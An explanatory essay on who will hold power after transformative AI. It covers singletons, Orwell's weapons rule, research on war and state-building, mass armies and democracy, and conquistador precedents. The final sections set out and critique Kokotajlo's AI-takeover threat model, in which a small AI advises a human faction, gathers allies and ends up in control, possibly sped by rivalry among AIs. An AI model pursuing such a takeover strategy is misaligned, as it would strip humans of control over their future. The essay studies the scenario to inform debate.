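# Unipolar and multipolar futures after transformative AI: large organised powers or individual agency

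## Two questions about power after advanced AI

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. People who expect it disagree about who will hold power once machines can do most human work. Some expect a single state, company or AI system to dominate. Others expect several rival powers, or a world in which individuals and small groups have more influence than they do today. The debate draws on economics, political theory and the history of technology, and the heads of AI companies now take part in it.

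Dwarkesh Patel, a writer who interviews AI researchers, expects the advantage to go to whoever can organise the most machines. In *What fully automated firms will look like* he describes companies whose AI workforces outnumber the staff of today's largest firms by orders of magnitude. If one AI worker found an idea, all the others would receive it immediately and in full. In a passage quoted in the blog post *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), Patel complains that most people imagine only that everyone will have a very smart assistant who works around the clock. He thinks they overlook what digital workers can do together when firms can copy and merge them.

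Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, bases his forecast on that assistant. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he predicts that everyone will have a personal AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. He expects small numbers of people to run companies "at significant scale", and the economy to have more companies with fewer people in each. Meta intends to supply these agents, so he is also making a case for the company's products.

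The individual's side had some early support. Karpathy, an AI researcher, noted in *Power to the people* that most powerful technologies reach governments first, then companies, then the public, whereas 400 million people a week were already using ChatGPT. He argued that large organisations benefit less because they already employ lawyers, engineers and analysts, so a tool with passable skill in every field improves them only a little. An individual is an expert in one field at most, so the same tool lets them do things they couldn't do before. But Karpathy was writing when GPT-4o was a leading model and a billionaire could buy nothing better than anyone else. He added that this would change as soon as money could buy a much better system.

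*All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, gives a reason to expect that change. In the 1960s, computers were large, expensive machines made by companies such as IBM. It took a movement of Californian hobbyists, working with small, cheap hardware, to turn them into something a person could own. AI is moving the other way, because developers make it more capable by adding computing power, data and electricity. The few who can afford these may capture all the economic value. The essay treats this outcome as a possible default but argues that legislators and institutions can still choose otherwise.

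### Unipolar, multipolar, singleton

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs borrow the sociologist Max Weber's definition of power as the ability to get the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. In a unipolar world, a single actor holds so much power that no other can check it. In a multipolar world, several actors hold comparable power and none can dominate the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used "multipolar" more loosely in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 17*, a reading guide to the book, summarises his multipolar scenario as any situation where no single agent takes over the world, which would cover two superpowers as well as a thousand competing firms.

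Bostrom also coined the term singleton in this sense. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005), a note that appeared in a philosophy journal in 2006, defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A world government would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach of Earth.

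A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine so strong that nobody could thwart its plans. Bostrom even allows for a singleton with no central authority. For example, if a moral code requires its followers to favour one another, other people may gain by joining once enough people obey it. If the code is also detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the world, it amounts to a single agency in his broad sense.

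A singleton may also contain great variety. Its inhabitants or their elected representatives could set its goals, and individuals could pursue different ends in their own lives, as citizens of a liberal democracy do. LessWrong's encyclopedia entry *Singleton* adds that this variety would have to stay within strict limits. The same is true in any state that enforces its laws, but people can leave a state for another one, which they could not do under a singleton.

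Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets large enough for its holder to achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require far more than the ability to destroy. A country that can annihilate its rivals but cannot stop them from annihilating it in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

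An actor with a decisive strategic advantage does not have to use it, so a world can contain such an actor and still have no singleton. Leaders may have scruples or be unwilling to take the risk. In Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom contends that many of the restraints on human leaders would not hold back an artificial system. People are wary of betting everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but a machine might not be.

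In 2005, Bostrom thought that life from Earth would more likely than not end up forming a singleton. He pointed to a long trend from hunter-gatherer bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies. This trend is fairly weak support, because today's international bodies can neither tax the world nor protect themselves if a large member leaves. He also said that better surveillance and reliable lie detection would make central control easier, while wider use of cryptography could make it harder. The economist Robin Hanson is perhaps the loudest advocate of the opposite forecast, according to *Superintelligence 17*.

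### Individual leverage

Individual leverage is how much one person or a small group can change large outcomes, relative to the resources they start with. It can be high or low whether there is one top power or several.

| | Low individual leverage | High individual leverage |
|---|---|---|
| **One top power** | A world dictatorship whose machines do both the work and the policing | A democratic world federation whose citizens vote, own capable AI and can start companies or movements |
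| **Several top powers** | Rival superpowers with automated armies and factories, in which no citizen counts | Many states that check one another, with citizens who can build, publish and organise on a large scale |

A balance of power among states or companies protects them from each other. It does not necessarily protect individuals, though people often ask for it for that reason. Two superpowers could hold each other in check for a century without either needing its citizens' consent.

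In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, Bostrom (2017) separated the two questions when he asked what would follow if AI developers shared their methods and code. Openness narrows the gaps among developers, which makes a singleton less likely and also makes it less likely that one developer grows strong enough to monopolise the benefits of AI. Bostrom treated these as distinct effects because, under a singleton, many people could still shape the future together or a narrow group could capture it, so someone can oppose capture by a narrow group and still want a singleton.

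The reason to want a unipolar future is that some dangers grow with the number of independent actors. Individuals with high leverage can also use it to do harm. Bostrom's example is an engineered microorganism that is cheap to make, devastates the natural environment and costs too much for anyone to defend against. If each actor able to make it had an independent 1 per cent chance of releasing it in a given year, the yearly chance of a release would be 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5 per cent, with five such actors and about 63 per cent with a hundred.

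Zuckerberg has a similar worry but proposes the opposite remedy. If only one person had a superintelligent system for cybersecurity, he writes, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, the same systems would find and repair the weak points. This depends on defence being about as easy as attack, which is plausible for software, where the owner of a flawed program can patch it, but much less plausible for Bostrom's microorganism. Zuckerberg also expects the police and the military to have more computing power than the public, and in some cases better models, so even in his world of empowered individuals, large organised powers would remain stronger.

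The main objection to a singleton is that nobody outside it can correct its failures. A badly governed state falls behind its neighbours, some of its people emigrate, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers at home. Bostrom lists these protections and concedes that none would operate in a bad singleton.

A period in which individuals have high leverage can also end because some of them use it. Bostrom considers a case in which the hardware for superintelligence already exists and only one algorithmic idea is missing. If everything else is public knowledge, a very small group could supply that idea and capture the future, which might leave everyone else with no leverage. A claim that AI "empowers individuals" is therefore incomplete without specifying which individuals and for how long.

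### Four ideas from economics and political theory

*Economies of scale* exist when a producer's cost per unit falls as it makes more units, usually because a large fixed cost is spread over more of them. Training an AI model is such a fixed cost, because the developer pays it once and can then run many copies.

*Transaction costs* are the costs of finding someone to deal with, bargaining, and writing and enforcing a contract. Ronald Coase used them in *The Nature of the Firm* (1937) to explain why companies exist when people could buy each task on the market. A firm grows until organising one more task inside it costs as much as buying that task from outside, so a technology can enlarge or shrink firms, depending on which cost it cuts more.

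In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning on the grounds that knowledge is dispersed. He wrote that much useful knowledge concerns a particular time and place, such as an idle machine or a half-empty ship, and that only the people on the spot have it. No planner can collect it all in time, but prices let people act on it without anyone having to know all of it.

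The idea that the state depends on cooperation is older. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), David Hume observed that the governed always have strength of numbers, so rulers have only opinion to support them. Even a despot who rules his subjects by force has to persuade his soldiers to use it.

Stead and Hobbs describe the modern version of this dependence. Heads of state have needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom might turn on them. Ordinary people have kept a stake in the system because states and employers needed them as workers, customers and soldiers, and needed their cooperation to govern. Loyal AI systems could weaken both kinds of dependence, and Hume's remark does not guarantee that rulers will always need human soldiers.

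### Four questions for any technology

A musket and a data centre have little in common, but the same questions apply to both:

1. What did the technology cost?
2. How many people had to cooperate to use it?
3. How fast did rivals obtain it?
4. Who controlled it?

Cost determines who can take part. George Orwell's rule about weapons was that expensive ones favour despotism and cheap ones give ordinary people a chance. The cost has to include the whole system, though, because a cheap AI subscription depends on a very expensive data centre. Karpathy's condition also matters, since a low price for the basic version means less if a rich buyer can get something far better.

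When a project needs many people's cooperation, many people are in a position to refuse. Needing fewer people helps the founder of a small company, but it helps a would-be dictator just as much. If AI allows ten people to do the work of a large firm, it may also allow ten people to do the work of a secret police force. So evidence that AI gives individuals more leverage does not by itself show that citizens will be safer from the powerful.

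The number of top powers depends most directly on how quickly rivals catch up, since a lead of a few months gives its holder little time to use it. Bostrom argues that a group's chance of winning grows faster than its size when each AI developer must make every discovery in-house, and roughly in proportion to its size when all share their ideas. In a race between one laboratory of a hundred people and ten laboratories of ten, the large laboratory would win half the time if the chance of winning were proportional to size, and about 91 per cent of the time if it were proportional to, say, the square of size. An actor with a decisive lead could also use it to stop others from catching up.

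People can use an AI system without controlling it. Zuckerberg promises free versions of Meta's AI to billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power, but Meta would still run the service and could change its terms. An open-weight model gives users more control because its developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone with suitable hardware can run it without asking permission. *All Watched Over* lists tighter restrictions on closed models and American weakness in open-weight ones among the trends that work against a decentralised future.

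Historians can answer all four questions without first knowing who won, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the outcome. The evidence is still thin, because few technologies have shifted power on this scale and the famous cases are a biased sample. People remember the small expedition that brought down an empire and forget the ones that vanished. We cannot estimate the odds of a unipolar future by counting such cases, but one good counterexample can disprove a general rule, such as the belief that cheap technology always favours the individual. History is least helpful on the number of people who must cooperate. Muskets, printing presses and atomic bombs all changed how many people a ruler needed, but people still had to make and use them, which may not be true of labour-replacing AI.

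## Guns, railways and mass armies, 1500 to 1970

In his October 1945 essay *You and the Atom Bomb*, George Orwell argued that an age tends towards despotism when its dominant weapon is expensive or difficult to make, and that ordinary people have a better chance when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones. He allowed for exceptions, and added that a simple weapon helps the weak only as long as nobody can counter it.

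Orwell's rule combines a claim about people and their own government with a claim about the number of independent powers. He thought the musket, which almost any country could make, had made the American and French revolutions possible. Smugglers could later supply even poor countries with rifles, so Boers, Abyssinians and Tibetans could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. Later weapons needed heavy industry, and Orwell counted five states able to wage war on a grand scale in 1939 and only three in 1945. He assumed that ordinary people lose power as the number of independent states falls.

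Moritz von Knebel's *Tearing at the Seams?* (2026) reviews research on the origins of democracy and finds little correlation between gun ownership and democracy, though we would expect one if cheap weapons protect ordinary people. Libyans owned about 15 guns per 100 people in 2007, but they still needed NATO's air power to bring down Muammar Gaddafi. This evidence counts against the idea that private guns are enough to keep a government in check. It is only weak evidence against Orwell's rule, because the dominant weapon in Libya was the aircraft, and Orwell would have expected people armed with rifles to lose.

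### Cannon, fortresses and taxes

Cannon spread in Europe after 1400 and could destroy walls in hours that had withstood year-long sieges. Italian engineers responded with the *trace italienne*, a fortress of brick-faced earth banks that could absorb cannon fire. These fortresses were enormously expensive, and an invader had to besiege them one after another. States also began to keep standing armies and drill them year-round, because soldiers needed training to use firearms. Many historians call these changes the military revolution.

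The economist Richard Bean argued in *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (1973) that siege guns meant a state had to be larger to defend itself. A medieval baron behind stone walls could defy his king for months. Once the king owned siege guns, the baron needed a modern fortress and a trained garrison, which only a ruler with a large tax base could afford.

Taxation is also central to Charles Tilly's *Coercion, Capital, and European States* (1990), which argues that "war made states". To raise money for wars, rulers created tax offices and treasuries that outlasted the fighting. They also had to bargain with the people who held the money, which helped some assemblies gain rights over taxes and spending.

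Frequent war cannot be the whole explanation, because medieval Europe had plenty of it and few strong states emerged. Gennaioli and Voth (2015), in *State Capacity and Military Conflict*, argue that war built states only once money decided who won. In their model, two rulers choose how far to centralise tax collection, knowing that the winner of a war takes the loser's revenue. A ruler gains from attacking when

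p × s × (R₁ + R₂) > R₁

where R₁ is his own revenue, R₂ is his rival's, p is his chance of winning and s is the share of revenue that survives the war.

Suppose one ruler collects 3 units of revenue and another collects 1, and war destroys a tenth of the total and leaves the rest to the winner. If money doesn't affect who wins and each side has an even chance, the poorer ruler can expect 0.5 × 0.9 × 4 = 1.8 from a war, which is more than the 1 he has, so he attacks. The richer ruler then has little reason to build up revenue that a neighbour may seize. If money gives the richer ruler a 90 per cent chance of winning, he can expect 3.24, which is more than his 3, and he becomes the attacker. Cohesive countries then compete to tax more, while divided countries, where centralising is harder, fall behind or stop trying.

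Gennaioli and Voth tested the link between money and victory on 374 European battles fought between 1500 and 1800. In their main estimate, which uses 257 of these battles, the richer side's chance of winning rose from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent when the revenue gap between the two sides widened by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread). A larger population gave no consistent advantage. They also conclude that money mattered more after 1650, a change their theory depends on heavily. But only 38 of the battles in that comparison took place before 1650, and the difference between the estimates for the two periods is well within the margin of error.

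The long-run figures fit the theory better. In 1500 the English crown's revenue per head was about one and a half days of an urban worker's wages, and by the 1780s it was more than fifteen days. Poland's revenue fell from half of England's to a twentieth over the same period. Its assembly of nobles could pass reforms only unanimously, and its neighbours eventually divided the whole country among themselves. In an earlier version of their paper, Gennaioli and Voth noted that Europe had hundreds of small states in 1500 and only a handful of powerful, centralised ones by 1800.

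Orwell's argument fits this period poorly. The flintlock musket was cheap, but an army that could win with it was expensive, because musketeers needed drill, pay, artillery and fortresses. The age of the musket included both the American Revolution and the absolute monarchy of Frederick the Great in Prussia. Prussia's army grew from 37,000 soldiers in 1700 to 181,000 in 1780.

In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that the military revolution explains much less than historians have claimed, some of whom used it to explain how Europeans came to dominate other continents. He says that Europeans seldom took large drilled armies overseas before the late eighteenth century. They relied on local allies and deferred to strong Asian rulers such as the Mughal emperors, while the Ottomans, Mughals and Manchus conquered vast territories of their own. He also doubts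 that rulers could learn from war which methods worked, because so many things affect the outcome.

Sharman's evidence is strongest outside Europe, but the Ottoman figures in Gennaioli and Voth's data also support him. Ottoman taxes, measured in days' wages per head, fell slightly between 1500 and the 1780s, yet the empire outlived the Polish state by more than a century. High taxes improved a state's chances of survival but were not essential. Guns did not determine which rulers managed to raise high taxes, since every European power had guns and only some built an effective tax system.

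### Railways and armies of millions

Gunpowder armies were small by later standards because large ones were hard to feed. Soldiers could walk to the battlefield, but wagons could not bring enough food for hundreds of thousands of men and horses, so armies lived off the surrounding land. Napoleon's troops moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed in one place.

Railways removed this limit. Helmuth von Moltke, later chief of the Prussian general staff, wrote in 1843 that a few million spent on railways would do more for national defence than new fortresses. According to HistoryNet, Prussia used its railways to move more than 15,000 men and 4,600 horses 175 miles in six days during the 1864 war against Denmark.

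To find out how much this mattered, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. They defined army size as the number of troops under national command for use against foreign enemies, which excluded reserves, colonial troops and domestic police. Because governments exaggerate their strength, they counted soldiers actually serving where they could find that figure. They also divided army size by population to measure how much of society each war drew in. Their main tests use 443 observations, each covering one great power in one year of war.

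Many scholars date the mass army to the French Revolution, when the government declared in 1793 that it could call on anyone to defend the nation. Onorato and colleagues compared each country's wartime armies before and after 1789 and found no significant difference. They then repeated the comparison for 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, in Italy. After that date, armies were about 2 million men larger on average, and the share of the population under arms was 2.1 percentage points higher. That share had averaged 1.6 per cent in the eighteenth century.

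France raised 732,000 soldiers in 1794, about twice its earlier peak of 1747, but this increase was modest by later standards. In 1918 the French army was more than six times as large as Napoleon's had been in 1812, and it included over 15 per cent of the population. National feeling may still have mattered. Onorato and colleagues used literacy as a rough proxy for it and found that higher literacy was associated with larger armies only where the railway network was already extensive. This may be because people were willing to fight for the nation long before it was possible to feed so many soldiers at the front.

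Each additional 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers. Once Onorato and colleagues accounted for the length of track, most of the jump after 1859 disappeared, as would be expected if railways had caused it. Warlike governments could still have built railways because they wanted large armies. Against this, the researchers cite earlier work showing that governments under military threat tended to nationalise their railways and influence the routes, but in most cases did not lay more track. They also compared Britain's army with its navy, which could not use trains at sea. Between 1813 and 1917 the number of sailors grew by a little over 150 per cent, while the army grew by more than 1,200 per cent.

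After 1970 armies shrank again, and the share of the population under arms fell back to roughly its level before 1859. Onorato and colleagues attribute this to guided missiles and other precision weapons, which can hit distant targets without a mass army at the front. In the late 1970s, Soviet planners feared that American precision weapons would defeat their plan to push a mass army quickly across Europe.

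The statistical evidence for this second change is much weaker. Great powers fought few wars after 1970, and the link between cruise missiles and smaller armies disappears when the two world wars are left out. Measuring nuclear weapons instead of cruise missiles gives similar results, so these data cannot separate the effects of the two weapons.

### What rulers gave their soldiers

Until the late nineteenth century, most conscription systems allowed the wealthy to avoid service, often by paying for a replacement. An army of millions needed middle-class recruits too. Onorato and colleagues found that longer railway networks were associated with universal conscription, meaning a draft that did not exempt property owners or let men pay for a replacement. They found no such link for conscription in general, which several states had used well before the French Revolution.

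One argument is that this dependence on mass armies strengthened the claim to vote. A ruler can conscript soldiers, but they fight better and desert less if they think the cause is partly theirs. He can promise them land or pensions after the war, but they have reason to expect him to break the promise once he no longer needs them. The vote makes such a promise more credible because it gives former soldiers a lasting say over taxes and spending. Von Knebel reviews several versions of this argument and notes that European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars.

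Onorato and colleagues found that democracies put a larger share of their population under arms than other great powers did, by about 1.3 percentage points. This gives some support to one step in the argument, that political rights may help a state to mobilise, but it does not show that mobilisation produced those rights.

The timing of suffrage laws has other possible explanations. Brookings' *Is Democracy in Decline?* emphasises the balance of power among states, arguing that democracy tends to spread when democratic powers are dominant, as communism spread when the Soviet Union was rising. Democracies were among the victors in both world wars, so some of the new democracies that followed may have resulted more from who won than from how many people fought. Some countries also extended the vote without a mass war, as New Zealand did for women in 1893.

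Scheve and Stasavage's own research in *Taxing the Rich* (2016) gives more direct evidence on taxation. They describe how people in the First World War demanded that states conscripting the labour of the poor also conscript the wealth of the rich. Countries that mobilised heavily raised their top tax rates much more than countries that stayed out. The top US federal income tax rate rose from 7 per cent in 1915 to 77 per cent in 1918. They found that extending the vote did not by itself have a comparable effect. This suggests that ordinary people gained because the state needed them, and that the vote alone would have brought them less.

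But many governments conscripted everyone without giving them a meaningful vote. The dates of universal conscription below come from Onorato and colleagues.

| State | Universal conscription | National elections |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia | 1813 | No elected parliament until 1848, then a system that gave large taxpayers more weight until 1918 |
| Japan | 1873 | No parliament until 1890; the vote for all men over 25 from 1925 |
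| Russia | 1874 | No parliament until 1906; one-party rule soon after the 1917 revolution |
| Britain | 1916 | The vote for nearly all men, and many women over 30, from 1918 |
| China | 1953 | One-party rule throughout |

Britain extended the vote within two years of introducing conscription, but Russia had universal conscription for more than thirty years before it had a parliament. The Soviet Union and Nazi Germany later fielded some of the largest armies in history under dictatorships. A ruler who needs his people to serve can therefore give them political rights, offer them material benefits or use terror. In the Chinese civil war the communists offered land, and many of their soldiers came from villages where the party had abolished the landlords' privileges. These soldiers gained something from their rulers' dependence on them, but they never gained the power to remove those rulers.

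### Whether democracy can outlast the mass army

*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) treats mass armies as one of several temporary conditions that may have allowed democracy to spread. States have existed for about five thousand years, and until the last two hundred almost all of them were dictatorships. Trends that last two centuries often reverse. Some ancient Greek cities, for example, were close to full democracies for about that long before the practice died out.

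Garfinkel bases his explanation on work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson. In a farming society, the rich own land, and the poor can seize and divide it, so the rich have much to fear from elections. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial employers also benefit from some things voters ask for, such as public schools. Industrialisation also makes refusing democracy more dangerous for the rich, because workers live close together in cities, strikes interrupt long supply chains, and the army consists of ordinary people with weapons.

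Machines that could do the work of employees and soldiers would remove most of these pressures. Garfinkel concludes that a major decline in democracy is more likely than not over the coming centuries, but admits that theories of democratisation are hard to confirm.

Great powers have had smaller armies since about 1970, so if democracy needed mass armies, it should have been declining for decades. In *Is democracy in danger?* (2021), the political scientist Daniel Treisman used several measures and found the proportion of democracies at or near its highest level ever. He saw nothing historically unusual in the recent rate of backsliding. *Why Democracies Survive* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion using evidence from 1920 to 2019, and finds that economic development and competition between parties have sustained existing democracies. The conditions that create democracy may therefore differ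 from those that sustain it, since a party that has just lost an election wants another one whether or not the army needs recruits.

This objection defeats the narrow claim that democracy depends on mass armies. It is less effective against Garfinkel's broader claim, because rich countries have continued to need their citizens as workers and taxpayers. In data from the last hundred years, economic development has always meant a large, productive workforce. No country has yet combined high income with little need for human labour, except perhaps a few oil states. Von Knebel gives reliance on natural resources as one reason the Gulf states have remained authoritarian while growing rich.

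The political scientist David Stasavage questions a different part of the argument, the idea that democracy is a recent exception. In Democracy Paradox's *David Stasavage on Early Democracy and its Decline* (2021), he says that early forms of democracy emerged independently in many different societies, including the Huron people of North America. This makes Garfinkel's count of five thousand years weaker evidence, since it leaves out people who governed themselves without a state. But Stasavage's explanation is close to Garfinkel's. In his book *The Decline and Rise of Democracy* (2020), he argues that early democracy was common where rulers had no bureaucracy and could do little without their people's consent. Rulers who acquired their own officials could more easily govern without that consent.

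### Fewer powers and stronger citizens

In 1815 the German Confederation had 39 member states. Prussia used railways to move its armies against Austria in 1866 and France in 1870, and by 1871 it had brought most of those states into a single empire, leaving far fewer independent powers in central Europe. Yet all men over 25 could vote for the new empire's parliament, and many of them could not have voted in the states the empire absorbed. Their power was limited because the parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, but the government needed parliament's approval to pass laws and needed these men to serve in the army.

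Railways did not always help large states absorb or hold smaller nations. *The Train Wrecks of Modernization* finds that in Europe they could strengthen separatist movements by connecting people within an ethnic region, or weaken them by extending the central state's reach. In Germany, where many people already wanted unification, the connections between people and the state's greater reach both favoured it.

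Orwell missed this possibility because his rule is based only on what a weapon costs and how hard it is to make. The number of people needed to build, supply and use it can change separately. The battleships and tanks he called tyrannical were too expensive for small countries, so they reduced the number of great powers. They also required millions of workers and soldiers, and in several countries those people won the vote, higher taxes on the rich, or both. A guided missile is also expensive, but it takes few soldiers to launch one.

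## Small forces against empires: Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

According to the usual story, two bands of a few hundred Spaniards brought down the two largest empires in the Americas in the early sixteenth century. Some writers on AI see these conquests as evidence that a small group with a modest advantage can overturn a large system.

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued against a view he had heard from other researchers, that an AI could take over the world only if it had more power than everyone else combined. One version of this view, which he later called the China argument, holds that China is far more capable than any single person and still cannot take over the world, so an AI would have to be vastly more capable than the most powerful human to do so.

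### Three conquests

Kokotajlo took most of the figures below from Wikipedia, and those for indigenous armies are rough.

| | Cortés in Mexico | Pizarro in Peru | Albuquerque in the Indian Ocean |
|---|---|---|---|
| **European force** | About 500 men and 13 horses in 1519, about 1,000 men in 1521 | 168 men | Usually about 1,000 men |
| **Opponent** | An empire of several million people, with a capital of over 200,000 | A larger empire | Rich port cities and the fleets of several states |
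| **Duration** | Just over two years | About a year to reach the capital, forty to end resistance | About seven years |

Hernán Cortés sailed to Mexico against the orders of the Spanish governor of Cuba. On his way inland he recruited peoples who resented Aztec rule. He entered the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and took the emperor hostage. When the governor sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him, Cortés defeated it and enlisted the survivors. The city rose against the Spaniards in 1520 and drove them out with heavy losses. They came back the next year with 13 boats for the surrounding lake and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors, against between 80,000 and 300,000 defenders.

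Francisco Pizarro reached Peru in 1532, just as an Inca prince named Atahualpa was winning a civil war against his brother. Atahualpa agreed to a meeting, where Pizarro's men killed his retinue and captured him. For months Pizarro gave the Incas orders through his prisoner. He then killed Atahualpa, took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of some Inca generals, and installed a puppet emperor called Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he could not retake Cuzco.

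Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander, sought to capture ports rather than conquer an empire. In 1506 he helped his king plan to seize the harbours that controlled trade across the Indian Ocean, and he captured Goa in 1510 and Malacca in 1511. In 1513 he attacked Aden, near the entrance to the Red Sea, but failed to take it, so Kokotajlo overstates Albuquerque's success when he writes that the plan was complete by that year.

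Kokotajlo later read a long nineteenth-century history of the American conquests, writing down his predictions before he started. In *Predictions questions about conquistadors* he ranked horses as the most useful Spanish technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He thought boats might rank higher in Mexico, where they may have been necessary for victory. He also found that Pizarro had questioned Cortés before setting out, while the Incas knew nothing about what had happened to the Aztecs.

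### What Kokotajlo infers about AI

He draws four lessons from the conquests and applies each of them to AI:

1. *A small share of the world's resources can be enough.* The conquistadors turned one part of the population against another. AI systems might likewise advise one human faction, help it win, and end up giving the orders.
2. *The advantage need not be overwhelming.* Spanish soldiers in armour could still be killed. An AI might need only better software for drones, cyberattacks, military intelligence and propaganda.
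3. *A conqueror can start out ignorant.* Cortés knew little about Mexico when he landed and learned as he went. An AI that knew little beyond its training environment might do the same.
4. *Conquerors do not have to be united.* Pizarro fought a civil war against other Spaniards in the middle of the conquest, and the Incas still lost.

The fourth lesson weakens the hope that several rival AIs would protect people by keeping one another in check. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* suggests that rivalry could even hasten a takeover. Each group of AIs would grow stronger by waiting, but if it waited, another group might seize the easiest resources first. A group with human allies could strike earlier.

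Kokotajlo claims only that a takeover by a small AI, in mildly favourable circumstances, is less implausible than people think. He adds that he is not a historian and that one set of historical cases proves nothing about AI.

### Steel and smallpox

The second lesson holds only if the Spanish advantage was small, which is doubtful. One reader commenting on *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* on the Alignment Forum quoted a military historian who put Native American armies thousands of years behind those of Europe and Asia in technology. The decisive advantages were mostly old ones, such as horses, metal weapons and disciplined formations, and a Roman legion would have had many of them. The historian also considered Portuguese warships practically unbeatable in the Indian Ocean. If so, Albuquerque had a large advantage at sea, even though some of his enemies had more cannon.

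Kokotajlo replied that technology mattered most but could not have been enough. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them his equipment and trained them to use it. In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he pointed out that many Spaniards exchanged their metal armour for Aztec cloth armour, which was more comfortable and almost as good. He also noted that the expedition came close to destruction several times. This shows that the Spaniards were vulnerable, but a vulnerable force can still have a very large advantage in battle.

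Matthew Barnett, another writer on AI, objected that disease explains the American conquests better than technology or strategy. Europeans had some immunity to smallpox, which Indigenous Americans lacked. Barnett cited estimates that smallpox killed between 60 and 90 per cent of the Inca population within a few years. Kokotajlo replied that if a small force defeats a society 10,000 times its size after disease has killed nine-tenths of the people, it has still defeated one 1,000 times its size. Barnett thought this missed the point, because a society that has lost nine-tenths of its people may no longer have a working chain of command.

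The timing of the smallpox epidemics supports Kokotajlo's argument in Mexico and Barnett's in Peru. In Mexico, Cortés controlled the emperor for months before smallpox arrived, and the epidemic then killed his allies as well as his enemies. In Peru, smallpox killed the emperor Huayna Capac and his heir in about 1526, and their deaths led to the war between Atahualpa and his brother that Pizarro exploited.

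Kokotajlo added a caveat that his lessons might hold only "in times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three history books. Albuquerque is his main evidence that small forces did not need disease to win, since no plague helped the Portuguese. But Albuquerque took ports, and the Portuguese did not rule the great Asian empires behind them, so his career is weak evidence that a small force could have conquered an empire without the help of disease. According to StrategyPage's review of Sharman's *Empires of the Weak*, disease was more decisive than military superiority in the Americas.

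### Who did the fighting

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall rejects the idea that a handful of Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. The Spaniards' indigenous allies vastly outnumbered them, so Publishers Weekly, summarising his argument, calls the conquest "in many respects a civil war between natives". By Kokotajlo's own figures, Spaniards made up only about 1 per cent of the army that besieged Tenochtitlan.

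Many of the others came from Tlaxcala, an independent state that the Aztecs had failed to conquer. Its soldiers fought Cortés in September 1519 before its leaders decided to join him. Two myths about the alliance are that a heroic few Spaniards won the war and that the Tlaxcalans betrayed their own people (Oxford University Press, 2021). The second myth assumes that the peoples of Mexico thought of themselves as one nation. The Tlaxcalans were fighting their own war against the Aztecs, and Cortés was useful to them. They received better treatment than their neighbours under Spanish rule, though the Spaniards broke treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

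The Spanish state contributed less than one might expect. SuperSummary's study guide to Restall's book explains that the conquistadors were not professional soldiers and that Spain could not have afforded to send an army across the Atlantic. But the conquistadors gained a great deal from claiming to represent a powerful king who would send more men. In Cortés's case this was partly a bluff, since the next Spaniards to arrive had come to arrest him. In Peru more men did come, and without them Pizarro's 168 men could not have lost four columns and still held the country. Albuquerque doesn't fit Kokotajlo's description of the conquerors as "non-state entities" at all, because he governed on behalf of the Portuguese crown and commanded its fleets.

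Kokotajlo accepts that allies did most of the fighting and sees this as support for his argument. In his talk he described military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". People back the leader they expect others to back, so each victory brings new allies for the next battle, and a conqueror never has to defeat everyone at once. On this view, the skill lay in finding allies, and Cortés had learned it from earlier Spanish conquests in the Caribbean.

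This reply saves an important part of the argument. Tenochtitlan shows that someone who starts with very little can assemble a strong coalition, which is enough to refute the claim that an AI would need more power than the rest of the world from the beginning. The case doesn't show that weak coalitions defeat strong ones, because the winning side was roughly as large as the losing side.

It is less clear that the Spaniards were unusually skilled at diplomacy. The Aztecs also looked for allies. QOSHE's *The Aztec empire's collapse shows why ruling through coercion and force fails* (2026) describes how their envoys went to the neighbouring Tarascan kingdom in 1520 to warn its king about the Spaniards. The king had just died, probably of smallpox, and the two states had been clashing since 1476, so the Aztec diplomats had to overcome decades of hostility. Cortés was an outsider with no such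 history, which may explain part of what looks like his cunning.

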